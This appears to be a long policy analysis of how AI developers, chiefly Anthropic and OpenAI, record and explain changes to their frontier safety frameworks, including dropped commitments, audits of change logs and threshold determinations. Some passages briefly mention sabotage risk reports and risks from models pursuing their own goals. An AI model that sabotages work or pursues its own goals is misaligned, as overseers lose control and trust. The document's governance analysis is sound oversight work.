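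OpenAI's change log for the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework is an appendix that lists 12 "key changes" and gives reasons for many of them. Because it covers only key changes, readers can't assume that anything missing from it stayed the same.

Other developers give readers less help in finding what changed. Google DeepMind announces revisions in blog posts, which convey the general direction well but tend to focus on what is new, such as the threshold for harmful manipulation it added in September 2025. Meta numbers its versions, so readers can at least tell that version 1.1 replaced an earlier text. xAI leaves readers to compare its two texts themselves.

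### Removals that look like improvements

Companies tend to put removed commitments under headings about something else. Anthropic's log for version 2.0 has a heading that begins "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models". Under it, Anthropic reports that it no longer promises to protect models at ASL-2, its basic safety level, against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. Anthropic's reason was sensible, since these models were not yet dangerous enough for copying to matter much, but a reader skimming the headings would not learn that it had dropped a commitment.

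OpenAI's log has the same problem. Four of its 12 items begin with "Clarify", and only one, "Deprioritize safety drills", begins with a word that suggests OpenAI will do less of something. The removal of persuasion is under "Update the Tracked Categories", and the new permission to adjust safeguards if a rival's are weaker is under the item that begins "Clarify our focus on marginal risk".

These choices may be made in good faith. People who have spent months improving a policy naturally describe the revision as an improvement, and often it is. A separate list of removals corrects for this habit because the drafters have to check the old text for anything missing from the new version.

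Anthropic already does something similar for its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former goals, each with its original wording, target date, outcome and removal date. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the company's bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic completed it on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

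A success like this is easy to report, so a better test of the format will be how Anthropic records a goal it gives up on. The archive is for goals that the company has "completed or meaningfully modified", and it isn't obvious that an abandoned goal would count.

### The promise to define ASL-4

A separate list of removals would probably have prevented a dispute in May 2025 over one of Anthropic's earliest promises. The company's AI Safety Levels go up with the danger of its models, and it had promised never to reach one level without having defined the next. The documents show what happened to the promise:

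- In September 2023, version 1.0 of the RSP committed Anthropic to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This included "warning sign evaluations", which are tests that show when a model is getting close to a threshold.
- In October 2024, version 2.0 changed what the levels meant. They had referred to both models and safeguards, and now referred only to safeguards. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The log entry doesn't mention the promise about ASL-4.
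- In March 2025, in the log for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "not to maintain" a commitment to have the tests for each safety level defined by the time its models reached the level below. For models at ASL-3, that meant the ASL-4 tests. The sentence is in the middle of a paragraph headed "Iterative Commitment", after a new promise to reconsider all the capability thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards.
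- On its website, Anthropic summarised version 2.1 as "minor updates". The summary includes the new promise but not the loss of the old one.
- On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

That day the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Lovely accused Anthropic of releasing a model it treated as ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, and asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

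A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and pointed to the October 2024 revision and to the descriptions of major changes in past versions. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, since the board has to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this reply and a correction to the article. The website's version history didn't explicitly mention the removal, but a redline linked from the same page did discuss it. This was probably the redline for version 2.2, since Anthropic lists none for version 2.1.

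The two sides were partly arguing about what "define" meant. To define a safety level, a company might specify which abilities require it, which tests give warning of those abilities, or which safeguards it consists of. Anthropic had specified the abilities. For example, version 2.1 had a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4. But it had not published the warning tests, and it had said little about the safeguards except that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states. It planned to add details in a future update.

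A reader of Lovely's article raised another possible defence, that Opus 4 may not have technically reached ASL-3 because Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic might then have kept the promise as worded, but the point of having the next level ready is to be prepared for this kind of uncertainty.

"Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic had recorded its decision in a public document seven weeks before the launch. It explained there that capability thresholds don't naturally come in matching sets, so defining everything one level ahead would add needless complexity. Its own thresholds support this, since AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, while AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4.

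But the promise was presumably meant to ensure that tests were ready before a model had to be tested, and the reason doesn't address that. Anthropic could have dropped the matching sets and still promised to publish warning tests for each threshold by some fixed point.

The log also failed in practice. A journalist writing about this promise initially missed the entry, and by Lovely's account the company's spokesperson first pointed to the October 2024 revision rather than the March 2025 entry that answered the question. The entry is also unclear about when the promise ended. "Not to maintain" could mean that the promise was still in force until March 2025, or that the October rewrite had dropped it and Anthropic had decided not to restore it.

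Lovely suggested that companies should flag any change important enough to need the Trust's approval. This wouldn't help much at Anthropic, because every change to the RSP already involves the Trust. Flagging only removals and weakenings would be more useful. An entry in the style of the Roadmap archive might have read:

> We removed our September 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, before training an ASL-3 model. We have set thresholds for ASL-4, but we no longer promise to publish the tests by a fixed point. Because thresholds do not group neatly by level, we will instead review all of them whenever we upgrade our safeguards.

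Had the same words been on the website, Lovely could still have criticised the decision, but not its concealment.

### Redlines and old versions

A redline would have shown when the promise was removed from the text. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 2.1 or the two rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0.

Redlines work best for small revisions. If the drafters rearrange a document, the software may mark a moved paragraph as a deletion and an addition, which makes a changed number inside it easy to miss. Drafters can avoid this by moving text in one revision and changing it in the next, or by publishing two redlines, one for the moves and one for the changes.

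A marked-up comparison is less useful for a complete rewrite, because almost every line would be marked. A table of destinations would work better. British officials often publish one when Parliament replaces several old acts with a new one. It lists each old section and shows where its content went or that it was repealed. A company could do the same for a safety policy in two or three pages. A table for version 3.0 would list the rule about publishing changes before they take effect, and the company would have had to mark that rule as weakened.

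Nobody can check a change log or a marked-up comparison without the old versions. Anthropic's website links to every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, although the policy commits the company only to keeping the current version online. Committing to keep the old versions online as well would take almost no extra effort.

Anthropic has two copies of version 2.1 at different addresses on its file server. They are probably the same, but a reader who finds both has to compare them to be sure. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of each official file, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma. Readers could then compute the hash of their own copy and check that it matches.

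### The fine-tuned models missing from OpenAI's log

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that its list of changes omitted a reduction in testing related to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrow task. For example, an attacker could fine-tune a general model on biology papers to make it better at designing pathogens.

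The 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to also run its tests on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", a passage quoted in a footnote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In version 2, OpenAI's instructions for testers mention fine-tuning only as an example of what they might do "if the weights will be released".

As Adler said, the log does not show that OpenAI has made its commitment to one elicitation technique narrower (elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do). Item six begins "Provide more detail on our capability elicitation approach", and readers learn from it only that OpenAI will consider a range of techniques.

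It is less clear whether the change itself was reasonable. Testing what attackers could do by retraining a model may seem pointless if they can only send it questions. When OpenAI released models with open weights in August 2025, it did fine-tune them for misuse and test the results. It also still tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, and acknowledges that this may require a separate variant. It treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that can require new tests.

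The weakness in this defence is that someone might steal the weights. OpenAI requires strong security for dangerous models for this reason, and a thief could fine-tune a stolen model as easily as a published one. Under the beta, OpenAI would have known roughly how dangerous the fine-tuned model would be.

The same commentary adds that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning commitment. If so, the new text was some improvement, because it was closer to what the company did. But OpenAI should then have recorded in the log that it had found the old commitment impractical, and why. A successor who reads only the log won't learn that the company promised these tests or that it didn't run them.

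### How to audit a log

Auditors should start from the old version of a policy. If they start from the log, they will find only what the company chose to list. The method has four steps:

1. List every provision in the old text that requires, allows or forbids something, or that defines a threshold.
2. Find each one in the new text and mark it as kept, changed or removed. Ignore changes of style.
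3. Look for every changed or removed provision in the log.
4. Divide the number that are in the log by the total number changed or removed.

Of the 15 provisions of OpenAI's beta examined this way, three survived in substance: the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision, the Safety Advisory Group consists of insiders, and the framework is a living document. The table shows the other 12.

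| Provision in the 2023 beta | What happened in version 2 | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion is a tracked risk | Removed | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological risks are tracked | Moved to a list of areas for research | Yes |
| Model autonomy is a single tracked risk | Split up, with only AI self-improvement still tracked | Yes |
| There are four risk levels | Low and Medium removed | Yes |
| OpenAI reruns its capability tests with safeguards switched on | Replaced by an assessment of each safeguard | Yes |
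| OpenAI holds safety drills | Given lower priority | Yes |
| High in biology includes help with new kinds of threat | Limited to known threats | Yes, in general terms |
| Critical in cybersecurity can require exploits "across all software projects" | Requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | No |
| OpenAI tests versions fine-tuned for misuse | Only an example, for models with published weights | No |
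| Independent third parties audit the test results | Third parties test models only if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it | No |
| "Unknown unknowns" are a category of risk | Removed | No |
| Teams that propose a change to the framework summarise the evidence for and against it | Removed | No |

The log covers seven of the 12 changes. OpenAI gave at least some reason for six of them, in the log or elsewhere in the framework.

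The score depends heavily on what counts as being in the log. A strict auditor would count six out of 12, rejecting the biology entry because OpenAI defines High in terms of "existing risk vectors" without mentioning that new threats used to count. A lenient auditor might accept any item on the same subject, counting the item on elicitation as covering fine-tuning and the item on governance as covering proposals for changes. The score could then reach 11, with only the independent audits missing. The best test is whether someone who had never seen the old version could learn from the log that the old rule no longer applied. The biology entry arguably fails this test, so seven is, if anything, too high.

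The sample isn't neutral either. Several of the provisions are there because critics had noticed the changes, which probably lowers the score. A full audit would go through the beta sentence by sentence. It would also check the new text for additions, such as the provision that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. The method above misses additions because they have no counterpart in the old version.

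A low score doesn't prove that a company was hiding bad news. The unlogged change to the cybersecurity threshold, for example, made the framework stricter. The forum commentary also supported dropping the "unknown unknowns" category, arguing that it had never made sense. It called the new rule on third parties weaker but "more honest", because OpenAI had ignored its promise of independent audits.

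A company that logged 11 trivial edits but left out one lowered safeguard would have logged 92% of its changes. Auditors should therefore publish the list of unlogged changes along with the percentage.

### Outside archives and trackers

Outsiders also keep copies of policies and watch for changes, which protects readers if a company edits a document without notice or takes it down. The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, saves dated copies of web pages and files. It is the best general source for a page that has disappeared, but it saves pages at irregular intervals. If its copies from 3 May and 20 May differ, a reader knows only that the page changed between those dates. It may also have saved a web page but not the policy document the page links to.

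METR keeps a public list of companies' safety policies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for changes that companies haven't announced. Groups like these can judge whether a change matters, but they depend on a few people's time, and their interests influence what they notice. A campaign group, for example, is more likely to report a weakened safeguard than a strengthened one.

Automated trackers can misreport what has changed. ConductAtlas (2026), which sells alerts about policy changes, reported that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework on 21 July 2026, but only the "Keep reading" links at the bottom of the web page had changed, because OpenAI had published a new article. The tracker rated the change as low in severity and probably editorial, but still described it as an update to the framework's "supporting materials".

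Its summary was wrong even about the links. The before-and-after text on the same page shows that a bug bounty notice dropped off the list when the new article was added, and that an article about teenagers' access to AI only moved down one place. According to the summary, the new article had replaced the one about teenagers.

False alarms like this waste a few minutes, though someone who gets enough of them may stop reading the alerts. Missing a real change would be worse. ConductAtlas counted only eight sentences on the page, so it was probably monitoring the page that introduces the framework, not the framework itself. OpenAI could have rewritten a threshold in the framework without setting off an alert.

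The tracker does record the time and a hash for each version it saves, which is worth copying. An archivist could do this for the policy document itself on the day it comes out, and run an automatic comparison whenever the hash changes, but somebody would still have to read the result. The most useful outside work on these revisions has come from people who read both texts closely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an earlier forum post on version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, are two examples. Neither company had published a redline to work from.

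## Explaining a major revision: announcements, authors' accounts and critics

A change log has room to explain a small revision but not a rewrite. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite of the RSP, version 3.0, at unusual length and in several places. The log entry only links to a web post, and the policy's introduction contains a further argument. The employee who led the rewrite published a personal account the same day, and critics soon recorded objections and some replies.

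### Two official arguments

Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaces that promise with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, such as security that could stop most states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic will work towards these but does not promise to meet them alone.

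In the post, Anthropic reviews four things it had hoped the policy would do:

- It would push the company's own staff to build safeguards. This worked. For example, they developed better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers.
- Other companies would copy it. This also worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months and lawmakers later drew on the idea.
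- When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed.
- Governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time anyone needed them. They have moved slowly.

The third hope failed because the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

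A single company may also be unable to implement the hardest safeguards. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

This is a good argument that Anthropic could not have met the old requirements, but it isn't enough to justify dropping the promise. If the safeguards were impossible, the old policy called for a pause. Anthropic also needs to show that pausing would be a mistake, and the post doesn't discuss pausing.

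The missing step is in the policy's introduction, where Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint but one party's restraint achieves little. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" and offers no evidence that a pause would have this effect. A successor who followed only the link in the change log would not see the argument.

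### Karnofsky's personal account

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, wrote a much longer explanation than the official one and labelled it as his own view, not Anthropic's. In 2023 he had worked with METR to develop the general idea of such policies, and he remembers three aims: to give companies a public target they would be embarrassed to miss, to have them try out practices that governments could later require, and to bring everyone closer to agreeing on the risks. He says that getting a company to pause voluntarily was never a core aim.

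Karnofsky also gives a reason for the rewrite that appears in neither the post nor the introduction. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a very costly pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, anyone auditing the company's earlier determinations would want to know about that pressure.

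This may be the best argument for the rewrite, because it depends less on guesses about what rivals would do during a pause. It is also the most awkward for a company to publish, which may be why it appears only in a personal account.

The explanations differ in emphasis too. In the official post, Anthropic lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" among three causes of the problem. Karnofsky thinks the poor prospects for regulation were not new and says the main purpose was to fix design flaws. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed competition. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in *TIME*, Kaplan didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

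These explanations can all be true, but they would lead a successor to different decisions. If governments became keen to regulate AI, a successor relying on the official post might reasonably consider restoring the promise to pause. One relying on Karnofsky's account probably wouldn't, because he doubts that unilateral promises of this kind were ever a good idea.

Personal accounts can also include small admissions that a company would leave out. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers extremely capable models. In the policy, Anthropic says that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Karnofsky adds that the threshold should ideally be lower, and that the team set it at this level partly because they were short of time. A successor who reads this will know not to treat the threshold as carefully chosen.

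But Karnofsky was defending his own project, and he did not work at Anthropic when it adopted the first RSP. His account is good evidence of why he wanted the rewrite, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic's drafters meant in 2023. It is also not part of the company's own documents. Anthropic could link to it from the change log, label it as personal and keep a copy.

### Reasons from 2023 and reasons remembered in 2026

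The official post's account of the four hopes is also a recollection, written two and a half years after the first policy. Older documents support some of the hopes better than others.

Anthropic's hope of influencing others is well documented. In its September 2023 announcement, it wrote that it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration" to policymakers and other companies. There is also some evidence that Anthropic hoped to push its own staff, since it planned in the first RSP to use future safety levels partly to guide its spending on safety and security.

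The other two hopes are harder to confirm. The closest match for the third appears to be a footnote from October 2024, in which Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation, but only if a rival's behaviour had led Anthropic to lower its own safeguards. On the fourth, the first RSP had a different plan, which was that Anthropic would pause if safeguards weren't ready in time. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

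In 2023, Anthropic may well have hoped for help from governments without writing it down. A careful record would list that hope as a reason remembered in 2026, and the plan to pause as what the company published in 2023.

### Whether the promise depended on competitors

After the rewrite, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise or used an exception that had always been there. The exception changed a good deal between versions:

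- In September 2023, Anthropic committed in bold type to pause whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to make them safe. It could loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In a footnote on measuring risk, it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.
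- In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly.
- In February 2026, Anthropic reversed the starting point. It now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case only if it has a clear lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, and to delay until it can.

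Karnofsky writes that the policy always included language about revising key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a fair description of the 2024 text but a generous one of the 2023 text, where the exception was for something close to a war. GovAI also calls the original exception narrow. Anthropic did not mention the broader exception in its change log for the 2024 version, so people who read the first policy and then relied on the log would have missed it.

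The critics' best evidence is in Anthropic's introduction to version 3.0, where the company writes that the previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 footnote. The drafters may have been simplifying, or may have thought the situation in the footnote was a remote possibility.

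Other evidence comes from what Anthropic employees told people. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, collects much of it. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast like Ulysses. Nobody else can check these private conversations, but the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had made a similar point in a public comment, telling a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear".

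Hubinger now says the comment was about where the lines were, not whether Anthropic might move them. The words allow that reading, though many people would have taken them as a promise. Another employee, Drake Thomas, also considers the comment a poor example. But Thomas concedes that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and regrets contributing to this. Thomas's admission is stronger evidence than Habryka's memory, because Thomas had little to gain by making it.

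Thomas adds that Anthropic had no secret internal version with clearer definitions. Staff relied on the authors' intent and on something like case law. The table shows which parts of the dispute a better record could have settled.

| Question | Evidence that survives | Would a record from the time have settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did "commit" mean in a policy that the board could amend? | The published text | Yes, with a one-sentence definition |
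| Did the 2023 drafters consider an exception for ordinary rivals? | The footnote about other companies' models | Yes, with a list of rejected options |
| Why did Anthropic broaden the exception in 2024? | The new footnote, with no log entry | Yes |
| When did it decide to drop the promise? | Thomas recalls early discussion of a new approach by January 2025. Zvi learned that the board approved it only "very recently". | Yes, with dated proposals |
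| What did employees tell outsiders? | Habryka's memory, a few public comments and Thomas's concession | Partly. Written guidance for staff would show what the company had authorised them to say. |
| Would Anthropic really have paused? | Nothing conclusive | No |

The dates in the fourth row matter because Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, both containing the old promise, after January 2025. Anthropic did nothing wrong by discussing alternatives while the old policy was in force, but outsiders can't tell whether it still expected to keep the promise that spring or was already planning to replace it.

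### What the critics preserved

Outside commentary is useful to a successor because critics write down what a company doesn't want to emphasise. The GovAI assessment, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, lists three changes that Anthropic left out of its post. Version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. It also drops the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, leaving only the higher one for a dramatic acceleration. Dropping the lower threshold also removed a promise to make an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable.

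Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to prefer it to the alternatives. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little to the danger. The third option was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They think this was best, partly because they had never considered a pause likely.

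They also asked for more promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases the most capable models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether it considered these.

The current policy partly addresses one of their concerns, that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't carry out even its own plans. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that its commitments about competitors don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

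Zvi is much harsher, while giving Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to act on it. Several of the objections in the post deserve a place in any record of the rewrite:

- People relied on the promise, for example when deciding whether to support Anthropic. Even if dropping it was right, the company should accept some loss of trust. Thomas largely agrees that people have a right to be angry, but wants more discussion of whether the new policy is any good.
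- Public goals are a weaker incentive than the threat of a pause. Karnofsky replies that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews still motivate people, and that staff work harder towards goals they can reach.
- If companies can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic's leaders should have been calling loudly for regulation. GovAI makes the same point. In its post, Anthropic calls government action "necessary and achievable" and plans to publish policy proposals.
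- Danger could now rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR raised this with *TIME*. Anthropic's closest answer is its regular Risk Reports, but somebody still has to decide that a report is alarming.

Zvi also says that a long and costly pause by Anthropic would prove the criticism wrong. Few companies include anything so specific in their own explanations.

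Zvi chose these quotations to support an argument, so they aren't a neutral sample. But the post names the speakers and quotes them at length, and many of the replies come from social media posts that their authors could delete. A company that wants a fair record should save the main objections and its employees' replies, and note which replies it endorses.

### OpenAI's announcement of April 2025

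When OpenAI announced the second version of its Preparedness Framework, it described the changes as "targeted improvements". It wrote that it had learned "a great deal" from its testing, outside experts and the field, but it didn't name a lesson or anything that had gone wrong. It did say that it was relying more on automated tests because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

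OpenAI repeated its conditions for adjusting its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, but didn't explain why it wanted that option. Anthropic made a larger concession to competition and explained it far better.

OpenAI was clearer than Anthropic, though, about the risks it dropped from its policy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, and it listed nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research. Anthropic did not tell readers that it had dropped nuclear risks.

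### A checklist for explaining an update

An explanation of a major revision should cover six things. The table scores Anthropic's official explanation of version 3.0 (the post and the policy) on each of them. An item gets two points if a newcomer could learn it from those documents, one if they could learn part of it, and none if it is missing.

| Item | Score | What Anthropic published | What other accounts add |
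|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | 2 | The thresholds were ambiguous, governments moved slowly, and one company might not be able to meet the highest requirements. | Karnofsky describes the pressure on risk assessments. |
| The evidence | 1 | Biology tests, an inconclusive trial and RAND's judgement. Nothing supports the claim that pausing alone would do harm. | Little. |
| Rejected alternatives | 1 | One: defining the higher safety levels so loosely that they would be easy to meet. | Karnofsky rejects waiting until the last moment, and publishing the new reports and goals while keeping the old promise. |
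| Who loses protection | 1 | Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. It doesn't mention the people who relied on the old promise. | Zvi and GovAI describe the loss of trust. |
| Dissent | 0 | Nothing. | Slashdot reports a unanimous board. Karnofsky mentions a debate among staff over whether the new goals would be as powerful as the old commitments. |
| What would reverse the decision | 1 | Conditions under which Anthropic would hold itself to stricter standards, but none for restoring the general promise to pause. | Little. |

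The total is six out of 12. OpenAI's announcement would get one or two, although its separate change log would raise the score.

Anthropic lost most of its points on items that would have taken a sentence or two each. It could have added a paragraph like this:

> We no longer promise to pause whenever we cannot reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level. Employees, customers and the public may have relied on that promise since 2023, and we are ending it today without notice. Some staff doubted that public goals would motivate us as strongly as the promise did. We would restore the promise if our main competitors made the same one and outsiders could check that they were keeping it.

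The first three sentences follow from the published documents and Karnofsky's account. The last is invented, and only Anthropic's leaders could say what the real condition would be.

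## Recording how thresholds were applied to particular models

Staff learn what a threshold means partly by seeing how their company has applied it, much as lawyers learn what "reasonable care" means from decided cases. Drake Thomas recalled that Anthropic's staff relied on something like case law. Newcomers can learn from a past decision only if somebody wrote down what the company decided and why.

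The tests used to apply a threshold can differ greatly from its wording. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest model at the time, describes the four main tests. They compare the model's score on questions about laboratory work with that of experts, in most cases the 80th percentile. None of them involves novices or the tools available in 2021.

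OpenAI connects the four tests to the threshold through the hypothesis that learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for novices. It also draws on red-teaming and earlier laboratory studies. Someone who replaced the tests without knowing the hypothesis could change what counts as reaching the threshold without editing the policy.

### What a determination should contain

A determination is the company's recorded decision that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards are good enough. It should contain:

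- the exact version of the model, because further training can change the result
- the evidence, including the pass marks and when the company set them
- the text of the threshold on that date, with the policy's version number
- the conclusion, in the policy's own terms
- the uncertainty, including what the tests could have missed
- any dissent, with the dissenters' reasons
- who made the decision, and when

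Several versions of a model may be tested, so a later reader who finds a score without a version attached can't tell which one it belongs to. OpenAI ran some biology tests on both Astra and a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses requests. On one protein design test, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI counted the higher score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities, used pre-release versions.

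### Precautions without an end date

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic did rule out a need for ASL-4.

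OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. It was the first system OpenAI treated as High in biology, though the company acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both decisions were sensible. Missing safeguards could contribute to an attack, which is worse than annoying some biologists with unnecessary ones. Starting early also lets a company fix its safeguards before it badly needs them. But neither company has clearly settled the question since. Anthropic still called its evidence ambiguous in February 2026, after a long laboratory trial. In September 2026, more than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", but added that laboratory studies might change this. Elsewhere in the same document, it said it had "determined"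 that Astra reaches High.

The four tests are unlikely to settle whether Astra reached the threshold. Astra beat the pass mark on three of them, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may have become too easy for current models. Retiring them would leave one pass and one fail. One of the three passes, on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra scored 63%, below the pass mark of 80%, but 90% if every refusal counts as correct.

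If a company applies safeguards as a precaution without determining whether a model has crossed the threshold, a manager who wants to relax them in 2028 can most easily argue that the company never found the threshold crossed. Whether a promise applies can also depend on a formal finding. In the dispute over defining ASL-4, one defence of Anthropic was that Opus 4 had never technically reached ASL-3.

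A company could give each precaution an end date. By then, it would have to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold or, if it can't, treat the threshold as crossed for every purpose. Anthropic has pointed out that newer models are available by the time a laboratory trial finishes, so for biology, companies may usually end up treating the threshold as crossed.

### A threshold that was hard to rule out

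AI R&D-4 was Anthropic's threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined, partly by subjective judgement, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

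Anthropic therefore also published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Publishing the report was a good way to handle doubt, because if the determination was wrong, Anthropic had already done much of the work that the correct one would have required.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the RSP dropped the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the difficulty with Opus 4.6 affected the decision. The timing alone doesn't prove that Anthropic abolished a test it was about to fail, as a sceptic could say, since Thomas recalled discussions of a new approach more than a year earlier. The current policy also has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, which covers some of the same danger.

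Companies should expect this suspicion whenever they rewrite a threshold soon after a close call on whether a model met it. In the change log, they could cite the last determination under the old text and state whether the same model would meet the new threshold, which would have taken two sentences for Opus 4.6.

### Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also moved much of this reasoning into Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months instead of with each model. The first came out with the new policy in February 2026, and another followed in August. Under Anthropic's July version of the policy, each report has to cover:

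- the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains, and whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any of the thresholds
- whether the benefits justify the risks, and why
- decisions since the last report to use certain powerful models internally, and whether they still look reasonable

The last item is unusual and valuable, because companies seldom have to reconsider a determination in public once the model is out.

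The policy also requires final approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then send the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve it too. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the internal feedback, so the public may not learn about any disagreement.

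Between the February and August reports, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. A different conclusion in August could therefore reflect a new model, new evidence or new wording. The August report's section on policy changes helps readers account for the new wording.

Because the reports are periodic, determinations also appear elsewhere. For example, Anthropic reported its November 2026 finding on automated AI research in a securities filing. That finding means its next Risk Report will probably need an outside review if Anthropic redacts it heavily. A single running list of determinations, with links, would save readers from searching system cards, Risk Reports and financial documents.

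### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI reached its finding on Astra's hacking abilities in stages:

- On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that Astra "may have" Critical capabilities. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
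- On 1 September, it announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. It was the first OpenAI model to do so.
- On 3 September, it released Astra and published the system card.

OpenAI resolved this doubt about hacking in 25 days, compared with more than a year for biology. Hacking is easier to test safely because researchers can try an exploit on a laboratory computer and see whether it works.

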